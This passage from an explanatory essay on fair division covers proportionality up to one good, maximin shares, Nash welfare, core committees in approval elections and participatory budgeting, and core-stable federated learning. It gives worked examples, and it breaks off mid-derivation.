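The heir who doesn't get the house passes this test, because adding the house to her share would bring it above half. The test therefore guarantees her nothing, and it becomes meaningful only when each good is a small part of the total. For example, if three heirs share 300 identical coins, each must get at least 99.

Agents can achieve proportionality up to one good by taking turns to pick their favourite remaining good. Before an agent's first turn, the others take at most n − 1 goods. From then on, each good she picks is worth at least as much to her as each good the others pick before her next turn, so she gets at least 1/n of the value that was left when she started. Her shortfall from 1/n of the total value is therefore at most (n − 1)/n times the value of the best good she missed.

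But taking turns can be wasteful. Suppose Gina and Hal value four objects as follows:

| | Clock | Desk | Lamp | Rug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gina | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Hal | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Gina picks the clock, Hal picks the desk, Gina picks the lamp, and Hal gets the rug. Gina values her share at 9, and Hal values his at 5, less than half of his total of 15. If she traded him the clock for the desk and the rug, she would have 11 and he would have 8. Both would be better off and have at least half of their own totals.

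A Pareto improvement can destroy proportionality up to one good, as Aziz, Moulin and Sandomirskiy (2019) point out in *A polynomial-time algorithm for computing a Pareto optimal and almost proportional allocation*. Starting from a division with this property and letting the agents trade until no improvements remain may therefore not preserve it, although the same process preserves ordinary proportionality. Suppose Gina values a painting at 5 and eleven prints at 1 each, so she is due 8. Hal values all twelve objects at 1. Gina has five prints and Hal has everything else. Her share is proportional up to one good, because adding the painting would raise its value from 5 to 10. If Hal then gives her the painting for her five prints, he gains 4 and she still has 5, but her share is no longer proportional up to one good, because another print would only raise its value to 6. Unlike the 1/n guarantee,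 this standard depends on which goods an agent holds as well as on how much she values them.

Maximising Nash welfare, the product of the utilities, avoids the difficulty. Conitzer and colleagues showed that the result is always Pareto-optimal and proportional up to one good. To prove this, we can consider moving a single good, since we can't mix in a little of another outcome as we did in the proof for cakes. Assume that everyone's utility is positive, and let m be agent i's value for the best good she lacks.

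1. Moving a good g from agent j to agent i cannot raise the product. After rearranging, this means that g makes up at least the fraction vᵢ(g)/(vᵢ(Aᵢ) + vᵢ(g)) of j's utility.
2. That fraction is at least vᵢ(g)/(vᵢ(Aᵢ) + m). Over all of j's goods, the fractions of j's utility add up to 1, so vᵢ(Aⱼ) ≤ vᵢ(Aᵢ) + m.
3. Adding up all n bundles gives vᵢ(M) ≤ n × vᵢ(Aᵢ) + (n − 1) × m. Agent i would therefore reach 1/n of her total with the good worth m.

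In *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019) proved the stronger guarantee that if one agent envies another, removing a single good from the other's bundle ends the envy. *Computing Approximately Proportional Allocations of Indivisible Goods* (2025) reports that the 1/n version also holds when each extra good adds less value the more an agent already has.

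Celine, Suksompong and Teh (2026) showed in *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* that, among rules that maximise some continuous, strictly increasing function of the utilities, only those equivalent to the Nash rule guarantee proportionality up to k goods, for any fixed number k. Suppose Gina values each of 300 coins at 2 and Hal values each at 1. Maximising the sum of their utilities gives Gina every coin. Maximising the lower utility gives her 100 coins, 50 short of her half. The Nash rule gives each of them 150.

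Finding the Nash optimum is computationally hard in general. Aziz and colleagues give a faster way to find a division that is Pareto-optimal and proportional up to one good, even when some items are chores. Their method first treats the items as divisible and gives everyone an equal share of each. The agents then trade fractions until no Pareto improvement remains, with the trades chosen so that the links between agents and the items they share form no loops. Because there are no loops, the method can then assign each shared item to one of its owners so that nobody loses more than one shared good or takes on more than one shared chore.

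### The maximin share

In 2011 the economist Eric Budish proposed a different benchmark, the maximin share, which extends cut-and-choose to any number of agents. An agent's maximin share is the most value she could guarantee herself if she divided the goods into n bundles and chose last, which means making the worst bundle as valuable as possible.

When two agents both value three goods at 5, 4 and 3, the most even split puts the 5 on one side and the 4 and 3 on the other. The smaller side is worth 5, so each agent's maximin share is 5, one less than half the total. This split gives both agents at least their maximin share. Giving one agent only the 3 would be proportional up to one good, since adding the 5 would bring her to 8, but it would leave her below her maximin share.

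The maximin share is never more than 1/n of an agent's total, because the worst of n bundles cannot be worth more than the average bundle. A proportional division therefore gives everyone at least her maximin share. The two benchmarks are equal when an agent can split the goods into n bundles of equal value. The maximin share is zero when there are fewer goods than agents, so it guarantees nothing to either of the two heirs with one house.

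Two agents can always both get their maximin shares by cutting and choosing. The divider makes two bundles that are each worth at least her maximin share, and the chooser gets at least half of her total value, which is never less than hers. Any number of agents with identical values can also all get their maximin shares, since the same partition works for each of them. Kurokawa, Procaccia and Wang showed that this can be impossible for three agents whose values differ.

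A division may look unfair even when everyone gets her maximin share. Caragiannis and colleagues worked on Spliddit, a website that computes fair divisions. In January 2016 a user complained about a test case in which three people shared five goods, each worth 200 points to everybody. The site gave one person three goods and the others one each. Each person's maximin share was 200, so the division met the standard, and the site's algorithm did not rank a 2, 2 and 1 split above it. The Nash rule selects 2, 2 and 1 because 2 × 2 × 1 is more than 3 × 1 × 1. Spliddit switched to that rule in May 2016.

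The Nash rule guarantees each agent only a fraction 2/(1 + √(4n − 3)) of their maximin share, which is 1/2 for three agents and 1/3 for seven. But in 1,281 real divisions from the site, it gave everyone their full maximin share more than 95% of the time and never gave anyone less than three quarters of it.

### How much everyone can have

When values are additive, a simple argument related to the moving knife shows that everyone can get at least half of her maximin share. Agents whose maximin share is zero need no goods, so we can set them aside. We scale the values of each remaining agent so that her maximin share is 1.

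1. If some good is worth 1/2 or more to an agent, she takes it and leaves. Each of the others had a partition into n bundles worth at least 1 to her. Without the bundle that contained this good, she still has n − 1 such bundles for n − 1 agents. Repeat until no such good is left.
2. Put the remaining goods into a bag one at a time. As soon as some agent values the bag at 1/2 or more, she takes it and leaves.
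3. Everyone else valued the bag at less than 1/2 before the last good went in, and that good at less than 1/2, so she values the whole bag at less than 1. With k agents left, the remaining goods were worth at least k to her, so more than k − 1 is left for k − 1 agents.

Later work raised the fraction from 1/2 to 2/3, then to 3/4, and then to 10/13 in *Improved Maximin Share Guarantee for Additive Valuations* (2025). The best result that holds for any number of agents is 7/9, which Huang and Zhou proved in *A Strongly Polynomial-Time 7/9-Approximation Algorithm for Maximin Share Allocations* (2025). They checked their main results in the proof language Lean. Their algorithm also adds goods to a bundle until an agent accepts it. It doesn't use the maximin shares, which are hard to compute. It starts with 1/n of each agent's total value as her target, since her maximin share cannot be higher,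 and lowers the targets of agents who end up without a bundle.

Ezra and Garbuz (2026), in *Improved Impossibility Bounds for Maximin Share Allocations*, showed that no universal guarantee can exceed 20/21. Four agents share eleven goods, which two of them value as in the first row and two as in the second:

| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | i | j | k | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
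| Two agents | 1 | 17 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 18 | 84 |
| Two agents | 1 | 14 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 19 | 84 |

Each agent can split the goods into four bundles worth exactly 21 to her. The first pair can use abc, def, ghi and jk, and the second pair dgj, aek, bh and cfi. Each agent's maximin share is therefore 21, a quarter of the total. But a computer check of all 4,194,304 allocations showed that every one leaves some agent with a bundle worth 20 or less to her, even though the agents' values are nearly the same.

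| Number of agents | Fraction always attainable | No guarantee above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 11/12 | 39/40 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 20/21 |
| Any number | 7/9 | 20/21 |

The largest fraction of the maximin share (MMS) that can be guaranteed to every agent, however many agents there are, lies between 7/9 and 20/21. In November 2026, two papers independently proved that the attainable fraction tends to 1 as the number of agents grows: *Approximate MMS allocations for large number of agents* (Feige and Grinberg) and *(1-ε)-MMS Allocations* (Lin, Liu and colleagues). Feige and Grinberg round the values of the large goods to a limited number of levels. In the simplest case, many agents then have exactly the same values, and small blocks of bundles that suit one agent can be rearranged into bundles that suit another.

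However, Ezra and Garbuz constructed examples for every sufficiently large n in which someone falls short of her maximin share by at least a fraction on the order of 1/(log n)². The shortfall may also shrink too slowly to help a family or even a city. Lin and colleagues bound it by a constant times (log log n/log n)^(1/8), and for a million agents that expression is still about 0.8.

For chores, an agent's maximin share is the lowest cost she can guarantee herself if she divides the chores into n bundles and gets the worst one. There is always an allocation in which each agent's cost is at most 13/11 times her maximin share, and Ezra and Garbuz show that no factor below 31/30 can be guaranteed.

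All these fractions assume additive values. They are lower if a bundle's value is the highest of several additive estimates, as when an heir could use the same objects to furnish either a study or a bedroom. Li and Sun (2026) prove in *Toward Constant-Factor Maximin Share Guarantees for Subadditive Valuations* that everyone can have 5/16 of her maximin share in this case. If we assume only that two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values, nobody knows whether some fixed fraction is attainable for every number of agents.

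## Committees and public projects

Council seats and public projects can't be split, like a clock in an inheritance, but the whole town shares the ones chosen, whereas the clock goes to one heir. In 2016 voters in Durham, North Carolina, faced four public projects, which were a new school, a larger library, a renovated community college and an improved museum. Fain and colleagues imagine that there is money for two. Slightly more than half of the voters want the school and the library, slightly fewer than half want the college and the museum, and a few people want each of the other pairs. Whichever two projects the city funds, the voters who want the other two get nothing, so no choice satisfies the 1/n guarantee. Funding the school and the college still seems fairer than giving the larger group everything it wants, and the core offers a way to explain why.

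### Seats for groups

In an approval election, n voters fill k seats. Each voter approves as many candidates as she likes, and her utility is the number of winners she approves. The candidates may be people, projects that cost the same, or films for a film club. A group of s voters is entitled to s × k/n seats, so a group needs n/k voters to claim one seat.

A committee W is in the core if there is no group S and no set of candidates T such that

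- T has at most |S| × k/n members, and
- every voter in S approves more candidates in T than in W.

In 2017, Haris Aziz, Markus Brill and their co-authors applied the resource interpretation of the core to committee elections, with seats as the resource.

Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness*, give an example with six voters and three seats:

| Voters | Approved candidates |
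|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c |
| 2 and 3 | b, d |
| 4 and 5 | b, e |
| 6 | d, e |

Suppose a, c and e win. Voters 2 and 3 then have no approved winner, and voters 4 and 5 have one each. Together these four are entitled to two seats, and choosing b and e would give each of them one more approved winner, so they block this committee. If b, d and e win instead, everyone except voter 1 has two approved winners and cannot have more. Voter 1 has one, but on her own she is entitled to only half a seat, so this committee is in the core.

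As in the weak core, a group can block only if every member gains, because a looser definition would leave some elections without any core committee. Suppose four voters fill two seats and each approves only herself. Any two voters are entitled to one seat. If a pair could block when one member gained and the other stayed the same, the two losers could block any committee by using their seat to elect one of themselves.

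### One voter and the whole electorate

When the outcome is a committee, the core implies only weaker forms of proportionality and Pareto optimality.

A lone voter is entitled to k/n seats, rounded down. The core therefore guarantees her that many approved winners, or all the candidates she approves if there are fewer. Suppose three friends choose seven films. Each is entitled to 7/3 seats, so the core guarantees her two films she likes. The ordinary 1/n guarantee would give a friend who likes seven or more films at least a third of seven, which means three whole films. If all three friends like that many and their tastes do not overlap, this would take nine films, but only seven are chosen. The core can also guarantee more than 1/n does. If a friend likes only two films, the 1/n guarantee gives her one, but the core gives her both, because two seats are enough.

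In an election with more voters than seats, no individual voter is guaranteed an approved winner. If 10,000 people elect a council of 20, each is entitled to 1/500 of a seat, which rounds down to zero. The ordinary 1/n guarantee would require an approved winner for everyone who approves any candidate, which is impossible if the town has 21 parties with separate candidates and supporters. A lottery could give each voter her fraction of a seat in expectation. Without a lottery, only groups have claims, and these are also rounded down. If 500 voters approve the same candidate, the core requires only that at least one of them approve some winner, because the other 499 are too few to claim a seat.

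The whole electorate is entitled to all k seats, and it blocks a committee if some other committee would give every voter more. A core committee is therefore weakly Pareto-optimal: no other committee makes everyone strictly better off. It can still be wasteful. Suppose 100 voters are filling one seat, and all of them approve candidate b but only one approves candidate a. The committee {a} is in the core. The other 99 voters are entitled to only 99/100 of a seat, so they cannot block on their own, and the whole electorate cannot block because a's supporter would not gain from electing b.

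Much of this happens because a group needs so many voters to claim a seat. The "Droop core" lets a group of more than |T| × n/(k + 1) voters claim a set T. When there is one seat to fill, a group needs more than half of the voters, so the 99 can insist on b. The threshold also matters in Durham. If 49% of the voters want the college and the museum, the ordinary definition entitles them to 0.98 of a project, so funding the school and the library is in the core. Under the Droop version, a group needs only more than a third of the voters to claim one project, so the city has to fund at least one that some of them want.

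### The search for a core committee

For lotteries, maximising the Nash welfare, which is the product of the voters' utilities, always gives a core outcome. This guarantee fails when candidates must be chosen whole. In most elections the product is then zero for every committee, because every committee leaves some voter without an approved winner. Even when the product can be positive, maximising it may give an outcome outside the core. In the earlier example of ten yes-or-no questions, the Nash rule answers yes to everything, because a single no would leave someone with nothing, but half the town can block this outcome.

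Fain and colleagues fix the rule by adding 1 to each utility before multiplying, with utilities scaled so that nobody values a single candidate at more than 1. In the example, the outcome under the new rule is no on everything. They prove that for committees its outcomes are in the core, on the utility reading, up to two units, meaning that no group can block if each member first adds 2 to her utility from the outcome. For private goods one unit is enough, and no fixed allowance below one unit works for all decisions of this kind.

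The usual counterpart of the Nash rule in approval elections is Proportional Approval Voting (PAV), which the Danish astronomer Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895. A voter with u approved winners contributes 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/u to a committee's score, and the committee with the highest total wins. This sum grows roughly like the logarithm of u, so PAV resembles maximising the product of the voters' utilities, as the Nash rule does.

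*Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) gives an example with only three voters in which PAV's choice is outside the core. Suppose Iris, Jonas and Kofi choose 18 films for a season. Iris and Jonas both like the same ten films, and each also likes one film that nobody else does. Kofi likes eight others. PAV chooses the ten shared films and all eight of Kofi's, since replacing one of Kofi's with the one only Iris likes would add 1/11 to the score and subtract 1/8. Iris and Jonas are two thirds of the voters, so they are entitled to 12 films. They can block PAV's choice by choosing the ten shared films and one extra each, which gives both of them 11 films they like instead of 10.

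By mid-2026, researchers had proved that a core committee exists in several kinds of small election. Dominik Peters showed in 2025 that with up to eight seats, at least one winning committee under PAV is always in the core, and that a core committee exists whenever there are at most 15 candidates. Berker and colleagues used an optimisation program to search for the worst election with up to seven candidates and any number of voters. In every case they solved, there was a committee for which every possible objection fell short of the support it needed by at least 1/(k(k + 1)) of the electorate, which is a twelfth for three seats. They suspected this held in general but could not prove it.

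In May 2026 Becker and colleagues settled the case of up to seven voter types, where voters who approve the same candidates share a type. This covers juries, hiring committees and most boards. They started from a fractional committee in the core, which always exists because of Lindahl equilibrium. They then rounded each voter's utility down to a whole number and looked for a whole committee that gave every voter at least the rounded utility. Such a committee always exists for up to five types.

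With six types of voter, it may be impossible to round a fractional committee to whole candidates without lowering someone's utility. Suppose six voters are the corners of two triangles, each side is a candidate approved by the voters at its two ends, and there are three seats. Half of each candidate gives everyone a utility of 1. Three whole candidates cannot, because two of them must belong to the same triangle and share a corner, which leaves some voter with no approved candidate. Letting one voter go without solves the problem, because she is entitled to only half a seat and cannot object alone. For seven types, a computer had to list 54,985 exceptional cases.

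Other researchers had accepted approximations, one kind of which requires an objecting group to have more voters for each seat it claims. In 2020 Jiang, Munagala and Wang showed that approval elections always have a committee that no group can block if each seat requires 16 times as many voters. By 2025 Gao, Sun and Vondrák had reduced the factor to 3.651.

### Payments that rule out a blocking group

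Becker, Greger and Peters (2026), in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, answered the question in September: every approval election has a core committee. Their proof gives each voter the same imaginary budget and sets the price of a seat at the combined budget of n/k voters, so that the whole electorate could just pay for k seats. Given a committee, they look for payments that meet four conditions:

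1. Each voter divides her whole budget between winners she approves and a reserve that she keeps.
2. She pays no winner more than she keeps in reserve.
3. For each losing candidate, the reserves of all the voters who approve that candidate add up to less than the price of a seat.
4. No winner receives more than the price of a seat. Winners may receive less.

If such payments exist, the committee is in the core. To see why, suppose that a group S could block with a set T.

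1. Charge each member of S for the candidates in T that she approves. For a candidate who is already a winner, she pays what she pays now. For a newcomer, she pays her whole reserve.
2. She approves more of T than of the current committee. For every approved winner that T drops, T therefore brings in an approved newcomer, and there is at least one newcomer to spare. By condition 2, each newcomer costs her at least as much as the winner it replaces, and the spare one costs her the reserve. In total she pays at least her whole budget.
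3. The members of S therefore pay at least |S| budgets, which is the price of |S| × k/n seats. This is at least the price of |T| seats, since S is entitled to T.
4. But no candidate in T can collect more than the price of a seat, by conditions 3 and 4, and a newcomer collects less. The total is below the price of |T| seats, so S cannot block after all.

In the film club, we can give everyone 60 tokens and set the price of a film at 10. PAV's selection has no payments of the right kind. Iris and Jonas have 120 tokens between them, and the ten shared films can take at most 100. One of them must therefore hold at least 10 in reserve, enough to pay for the extra film. If the club replaces one of Kofi's films with Iris's own, these payments work:

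| | Each shared film | Iris's own film | Each of Kofi's seven films | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4.80 | 6 | | 6 |
| Jonas | 5.20 | | | 8 |
| Kofi | | | 7.50 | 7.50 |

Jonas's own film and Kofi's eighth film lose, and their supporters hold only 8 and 7.50 tokens, respectively. The new selection gives Iris 11 films, Jonas 10 and Kofi 7.

The four conditions are stricter than the core. They hold exactly when a committee has a property that Becker and colleagues call "core+", which also rules out objections in which voters take part fractionally and propose fractions of candidates. A computer can check core+ in polynomial time, whereas checking whether a committee is in the core is computationally hard.

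Core+ also guarantees representation to a group on average, not just to one member. If the members of a group large enough for ℓ seats all approve the same losing candidate, they approve more than ℓ − 1 winners on average. In the town that elects 20 councillors, 1,500 voters who all approve the same loser must approve more than two winners on average.

### Where the payments come from

PAV almost provides them. Suppose each voter has a budget of 1, so a seat costs n/k, and a voter with u approved winners pays each of them 1/(u + 1) and keeps 1/(u + 1). These payments meet conditions 1 and 2. For condition 3, suppose the supporters of a losing candidate had at least n/k left in total. Electing her as well would raise each supporter's score by 1/(u + 1), the amount that supporter has left, so the total score would rise by at least n/k.

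The committee now has k + 1 members, so one must be removed. Removing a member lowers each supporter's contribution to the score by 1/u, where u is the number of members that supporter approves in the enlarged committee. Summed over all members, each voter's losses are at most 1, so the total is at most n. Removing some member therefore lowers the score by at most n/(k + 1), which is less than the gain of at least n/k from adding the extra member. The swap would have raised the score, so PAV could not have chosen the original committee.

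Only condition 4 can fail. In the film club, with equal payments, Iris and Jonas each pay about 5.45 tokens for every film they share, so each of these films receives about 10.9 tokens, more than its price of 10.

Becker and colleagues therefore allow unequal payments and score them with a new measure, "harmonic entropy". It is higher the more evenly a voter spreads her budget, and it equals the PAV score when the payments and the reserve are all equal. For an unequal budget, they lower the largest parts to a common level, chosen so that the amount freed makes a new part of the same size, and repeat this until all the parts are equal. The entropy is the PAV value of that equal split, minus the sum of the largest part's size before each step.

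For example, a voter who keeps 1/2 and pays 1/3 and 1/6 needs three steps:

| Parts | Largest part |
|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 5/18, 5/18, 5/18, 1/6 | 5/18 |
| 5/24, 5/24, 5/24, 5/24, 1/6 | 5/24 |
| six parts of 1/6 | |

Six equal parts represent a reserve and five approved winners, which gives a proportional approval voting (PAV) score of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or about 2.28. Subtracting the three largest parts leaves about 1.30. An equal split into thirds would score 1 + 1/2, or 1.5.

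The definition looks odd, but it is built so that adding an approved candidate in this way raises a voter's entropy by exactly her reserve, as it does under PAV. The value of a committee is the highest total entropy of any payments that meet conditions 1, 2 and 4, and the harmonic entropy rule elects the committee with the highest value. Condition 3 then follows from a swap:

- **Adding a candidate.** Suppose the supporters of some loser hold reserves of R, and R is at least n/k. If they all make room for her, total entropy rises by R, but she may receive more than the price. In that case, mix the new payments with the old ones and give the new ones a weight of n/k divided by R. She then receives at most n/k. Because entropy is a concave function, the mixture keeps at least that fraction of the gain, which is n/k.
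- **Removing a candidate.** With k + 1 winners, let voters spend their reserves on approved winners who have not yet received the full price, until no more such payments are possible. All the payments together are at most n, so some winner receives n/(k + 1) or less. Remove her, and let each of her supporters keep the money as a new reserve. If the payments are chosen suitably, each supporter's entropy falls by exactly the amount she gets back, so the total falls by at most n/(k + 1).

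The swap raises the committee's value by at least n/k − n/(k + 1), so a committee with the highest value satisfies condition 3. Such a committee meets all four conditions and is in the core.

Besides establishing existence, the rule selects committees that are fully Pareto-optimal, so in the election with 100 voters it picks the candidate everyone approves. A limiting argument shows that the Droop core is never empty either, which confirms the pattern Berker and colleagues had found for small elections.

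Finding the committee with the highest value is computationally hard, but the swap argument works for any committee that no single swap improves by much. A computer can start with any committee and keep making swaps that improve it by enough, and this reaches a core committee in polynomial time. For 20 seats, this takes at most about 3,000 swaps, however many people vote. The resulting committee may not be Pareto optimal. Chris Dong showed in 2026 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always combine Pareto optimality with even a weak form of representation for groups.

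OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the rule and the proof in a long interactive session with the authors. They had been looking for a better approximation and reached a factor of about 2.065. They kept asking the model to improve the bound and try other objectives, which led it to the entropy approach. They also suggested aiming for core+ instead of the core. They then rewrote the proofs for human readers, with some help from Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The proof assistant Lean has verified that the core is never empty under the ordinary requirement of n/k voters per seat.

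### Projects with different costs

In participatory budgeting, projects have different costs, and residents may value them to different degrees. Utilities are additive. A group S of the n residents can again object if its share of the budget b, which is b × |S|/n, could fund a set of projects that every member prefers to the chosen set.

The core can now be empty. Fain and colleagues give an example with a budget of 3, three voters, and three projects that cost 2 each:

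| | Project a | Project b | Project c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Voter 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The town can fund only one project. If it funds a, voters 2 and 3 can use their combined share of 2 to fund c, which gives each of them 0.5 more. In the same way, voters 1 and 3 block b with a, and voters 1 and 2 block c with b.

Within days of the committee proof, Skowron's (2026) *Core Up-To-One for Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* extended it to this setting with a small allowance. If each voter's utilities are scaled so that her favourite project is worth 1, there is always a set of projects within the budget such that no group can afford an alternative that gives every member at least one unit more. The example shows why some allowance is necessary. Nobody in it gains more than half a unit by blocking, so with this allowance any of the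 three projects is acceptable.

The rule modifies harmonic entropy by measuring payments per unit of utility, so a voter pays at most her reserve multiplied by the project's utility to her. It also replaces the fixed number of seats with a charge, subtracting n/b from the score for each unit of money spent. If a set of projects costs more than the budget, at least one of them adds less entropy than its charge, and removing it improves the score, so the winning set is always affordable. The rest of the proof follows the one for committees. Members who each gained a full unit would have to pay their whole budgets for the alternative, but the payments for it cannot total that much.

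If voters only approve or disapprove of projects, every gain is a whole number, so the allowance disappears and the exact core exists whatever the projects cost. With graded utilities, the allowance matters most when the town funds only a few projects. Groups that would otherwise get nothing can still object. For example, if half of the voters share a favourite project that costs half the budget, funding it would give each of them a full unit, so they can object to an outcome that gives none of them anything.

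### Choosing among core committees

An election may have many core committees, and some of them look unfair. Skowron (2026), in *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities*, imagines 1,000 voters who fill 20 seats from three lists of ten candidates. List A has the support of everyone, list B of 501 voters and list C of only one, who also approves the other two:

| Voters | Approved lists | Winners they approve if A and C win |
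|---|---|---|
| 500 | A and B | 10 |
| 499 | A | 10 |
| 1 | A, B and C | 20 |

Electing A and C is in the core, even though ten seats go to list C, which has one supporter. The 499 and the single voter already have as many approved winners as they can get, so they will not join an objection. The other 500 are entitled to ten seats, which cannot give them more than the ten approved winners they already have. Under the core, any seats they give to list A count entirely against their ten, as if nobody else had contributed. If A's seats were instead counted equally against everyone's entitlement, the 500 would still have half of theirs left for list B.

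The Method of Equal Shares, which Dominik Peters and Skowron introduced in 2020, does share the cost. Each voter gets a budget of k/n of a seat, and the method repeatedly elects the candidate whose supporters can pay for the seat at the lowest price per supporter. Here everyone spends half of their budget on list A. The 501 supporters of list B can then pay for five more seats, and list C gets none. Five seats remain empty because the other voters approve nobody else.

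But the method can choose an outcome outside the core in other elections. It lets voters spend their whole budget, so they may have nothing left to support an objection. Skowron proposes a standard that rules out electing A and C, and proves that the Method of Equal Shares always meets it up to one project, even when projects have costs and voters have graded utilities.

Another advantage of Equal Shares is that each winner's supporters pay for her seat in full, so a town can show voters who paid for what. Under the harmonic entropy rule, the payments may not fully cover a winner's seat. Baychkov (2026), in *Beyond the Limits of Welfarism*, reports that Aziz and Vollen fixed this in October by charging for each seat, as Skowron's rule charges for costs, and that their committees still satisfy core+.

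Baychkov makes the same change to PAV, so that a candidate wins a seat only if she adds at least n/k to the score. In one of his examples, 11 voters have three seats to fill. Nine of them approve the most popular candidate and seven approve the next. PAV fills all three seats and the Method of Equal Shares fills two. The new rule fills only one, because the second candidate would add 3.5 to the score, which is below the threshold of about 3.67. A town can fill the empty seats afterwards by some other criterion, such as total approvals.

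A lottery over committees would restore the fractions that lone voters lose to rounding, but the committee drawn can give a voter less than she is owed. Suppose two voters fill two seats. Each has a favourite worth 1 to her and nothing to the other voter, and both value a third candidate at 0.9. Each voter is entitled to one seat, and so to a utility of 1, and only the committee of the two favourites gives both voters that much. But if the third candidate is always chosen and a coin toss decides which favourite takes the other seat, each voter's expected utility is 1.4. Both prefer this lottery, although one of them will end up with only 0.9.

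*Best-of-Both Worlds Proportionality in Structured Committee Elections* (2026) proves that with graded utilities, a lottery in the core may have to include committees that leave some voter or group short in this way. It also shows how to turn a fractional core committee into a lottery in which every possible result is in the core up to one candidate.

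## One prediction model for many data holders

Suppose three hospitals want a model that predicts which patients will need intensive care, but none may share its patients' records. They can use federated learning, which trains a model on data that stay where they are. A server sends the current model to the hospitals. Each hospital improves it on its own records and sends back only the updated model. The server then combines the updated models into a new one and repeats the process (Belgoumri, Bouadjenek and colleagues, *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning*, 2024). The simplest way to combine them is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which takes a weighted average, usually with more weight for hospitals with more data.

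All three hospitals use the same model, although their patients differ. Choosing it is a public decision, like choosing the site of a library. The outcomes are the possible models, and each hospital's utility depends on how well the model predicts for its own patients.

### From losses to utilities

Training algorithms minimise a loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. Chaudhury, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability*, were the first to apply the core to this setting. They define agent i's utility from a model θ as

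uᵢ(θ) = M − (agent i's expected loss under θ),

where M is a constant above the loss of the worst model for that agent. They call a model core-stable if it is in the core on the utility reading. Like every core outcome, such a model is proportional and Pareto-optimal.

The constant is necessary because minimising the product of the losses can favour unequal losses. Zhang, Malekmohammadi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning* that losses of 1/3 and 2/3 have a smaller product than two losses of 1/2. Earlier that year, they had already proposed maximising the sum of log(M − loss) to reach Kelly's proportional fairness, but they did not connect it with the core.

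Unlike the residents of a town, a hospital can leave and train its own model, and it may want to even if the shared model is core stable. Suppose the shared model gives one of three hospitals a utility of 0.4, and the hospital could reach 0.9 alone. It cannot block the shared model, because a third of 0.9 is only 0.3, but it would get the full 0.9 if it left. *Does Egalitarian Fairness Lead to Instability?* (Gao, 2024) uses "core stability" in a different sense, for federations that no group of members would want to leave.

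### A fixed point and a training rule

To show that core-stable models exist, Chaudhury and colleagues assign to each model θ the set of models d that maximise

u₁(d)/u₁(θ) + … + uₙ(d)/uₙ(θ).

If some θ belongs to its own set, no model has a sum above n, because θ's own sum is n. This is Kelly's condition, so θ is in the core.

Such a θ exists by Kakutani's fixed-point theorem if the possible models form a compact convex set, the utilities are continuous, and, for any positive weights, the models that maximise the weighted sum of utilities form a convex set. These conditions hold if the loss is a convex function of the model's parameters, as in linear and logistic regression. The Nash welfare theorem then also applies directly, because the utility set is upper convex. Averaging the parameters of two models produces a model that gives each data holder at least the average of their utilities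 from the two.

The training method, CoreFed, therefore maximises the product of the utilities, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms. Each agent sends the server her change to the model and her current loss. Before averaging the changes, the server divides each one by the agent's utility, which is M minus her loss. If one agent's utility is 0.5 and another's is 2, the first agent's change counts four times as much. Agents can also have different weights, for instance based on how much data they contribute, which leads to the weighted version of the guarantee.

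Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the theorem does not cover them. For smooth networks, Chaudhury and colleagues prove only that no group can object by proposing a model close to the trained one, and even this guarantee is approximate.

### The experiments

Chaudhury and colleagues compared CoreFed with FedAvg on three standard datasets: Adult (census records), MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories). They gave the agents different mixtures of categories, so that their interests diverged. With three agents, the utilities were:

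| Dataset and model | FedAvg | CoreFed |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 2.59, 0.77, 1.46 | 2.62, 0.90, 1.53 |
| MNIST, small network | 0.34, 0.29, 0.92 | 0.36, 0.41, 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 0.63, 1.40, 0.51 | 0.73, 1.35, 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | 0.25, 3.25, 3.46 | 1.63, 3.17, 3.32 |
| CIFAR-10, noise added for agents 2 and 3 | 3.28, 3.30, 1.42 | 3.26, 3.27, 1.95 |

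CoreFed raised the lowest utility in every row, and the other agents lost little or nothing. In a test with ten agents, six gained and four lost. The lowest utility rose from 1.15 to 1.42, and the average from 2.52 to 2.55.

FedAvg clearly violates the 1/n guarantee only with the larger network. There the first agent can get at least 1.63, so the guarantee entitles her to at least 0.54, but FedAvg gives her 0.25. On Adult, all three agents do better under CoreFed than under FedAvg. The objectives alone cannot explain this, because a model that minimises the average loss cannot be worse for everyone than another model. Some of the difference must come from how close training came to minimising each objective or from the data used to measure the losses.

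Chaudhury and colleagues checked in their experiments that the ratios of FedAvg's utilities to CoreFed's add up to less than n. This rules out only FedAvg's model as an alternative, while the core requires that no group can object with any model, so the experiments do not show that the CoreFed models are in the core. They also mistakenly derive the sum-of-ratios condition from the core by letting S be the whole population. The condition is proportional fairness, which the core does not imply, as the earlier example with utilities (1, 1) and (0.5, 1.6) showed. The existence proof is unaffected because it first establishes proportional fairness, the stronger condition.

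### The effect of M

Adding a constant to an agent's utilities can change which outcomes are proportional, and M is such a constant. Suppose ten agents train a model, every expected loss lies between 0 and 0.5, and M is 1. An agent's utility, M minus her expected loss, is then 0.5 under the worst model and 1 under the best. Her proportional share is a tenth of the best, or 0.1, so every model passes the 1/n test, even one that is the worst possible for everybody.

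In general, let b be an agent's lowest possible loss and w her highest. Every model satisfies her guarantee if

M − w ≥ (M − b)/n.

Multiplying by n and collecting the terms with M gives

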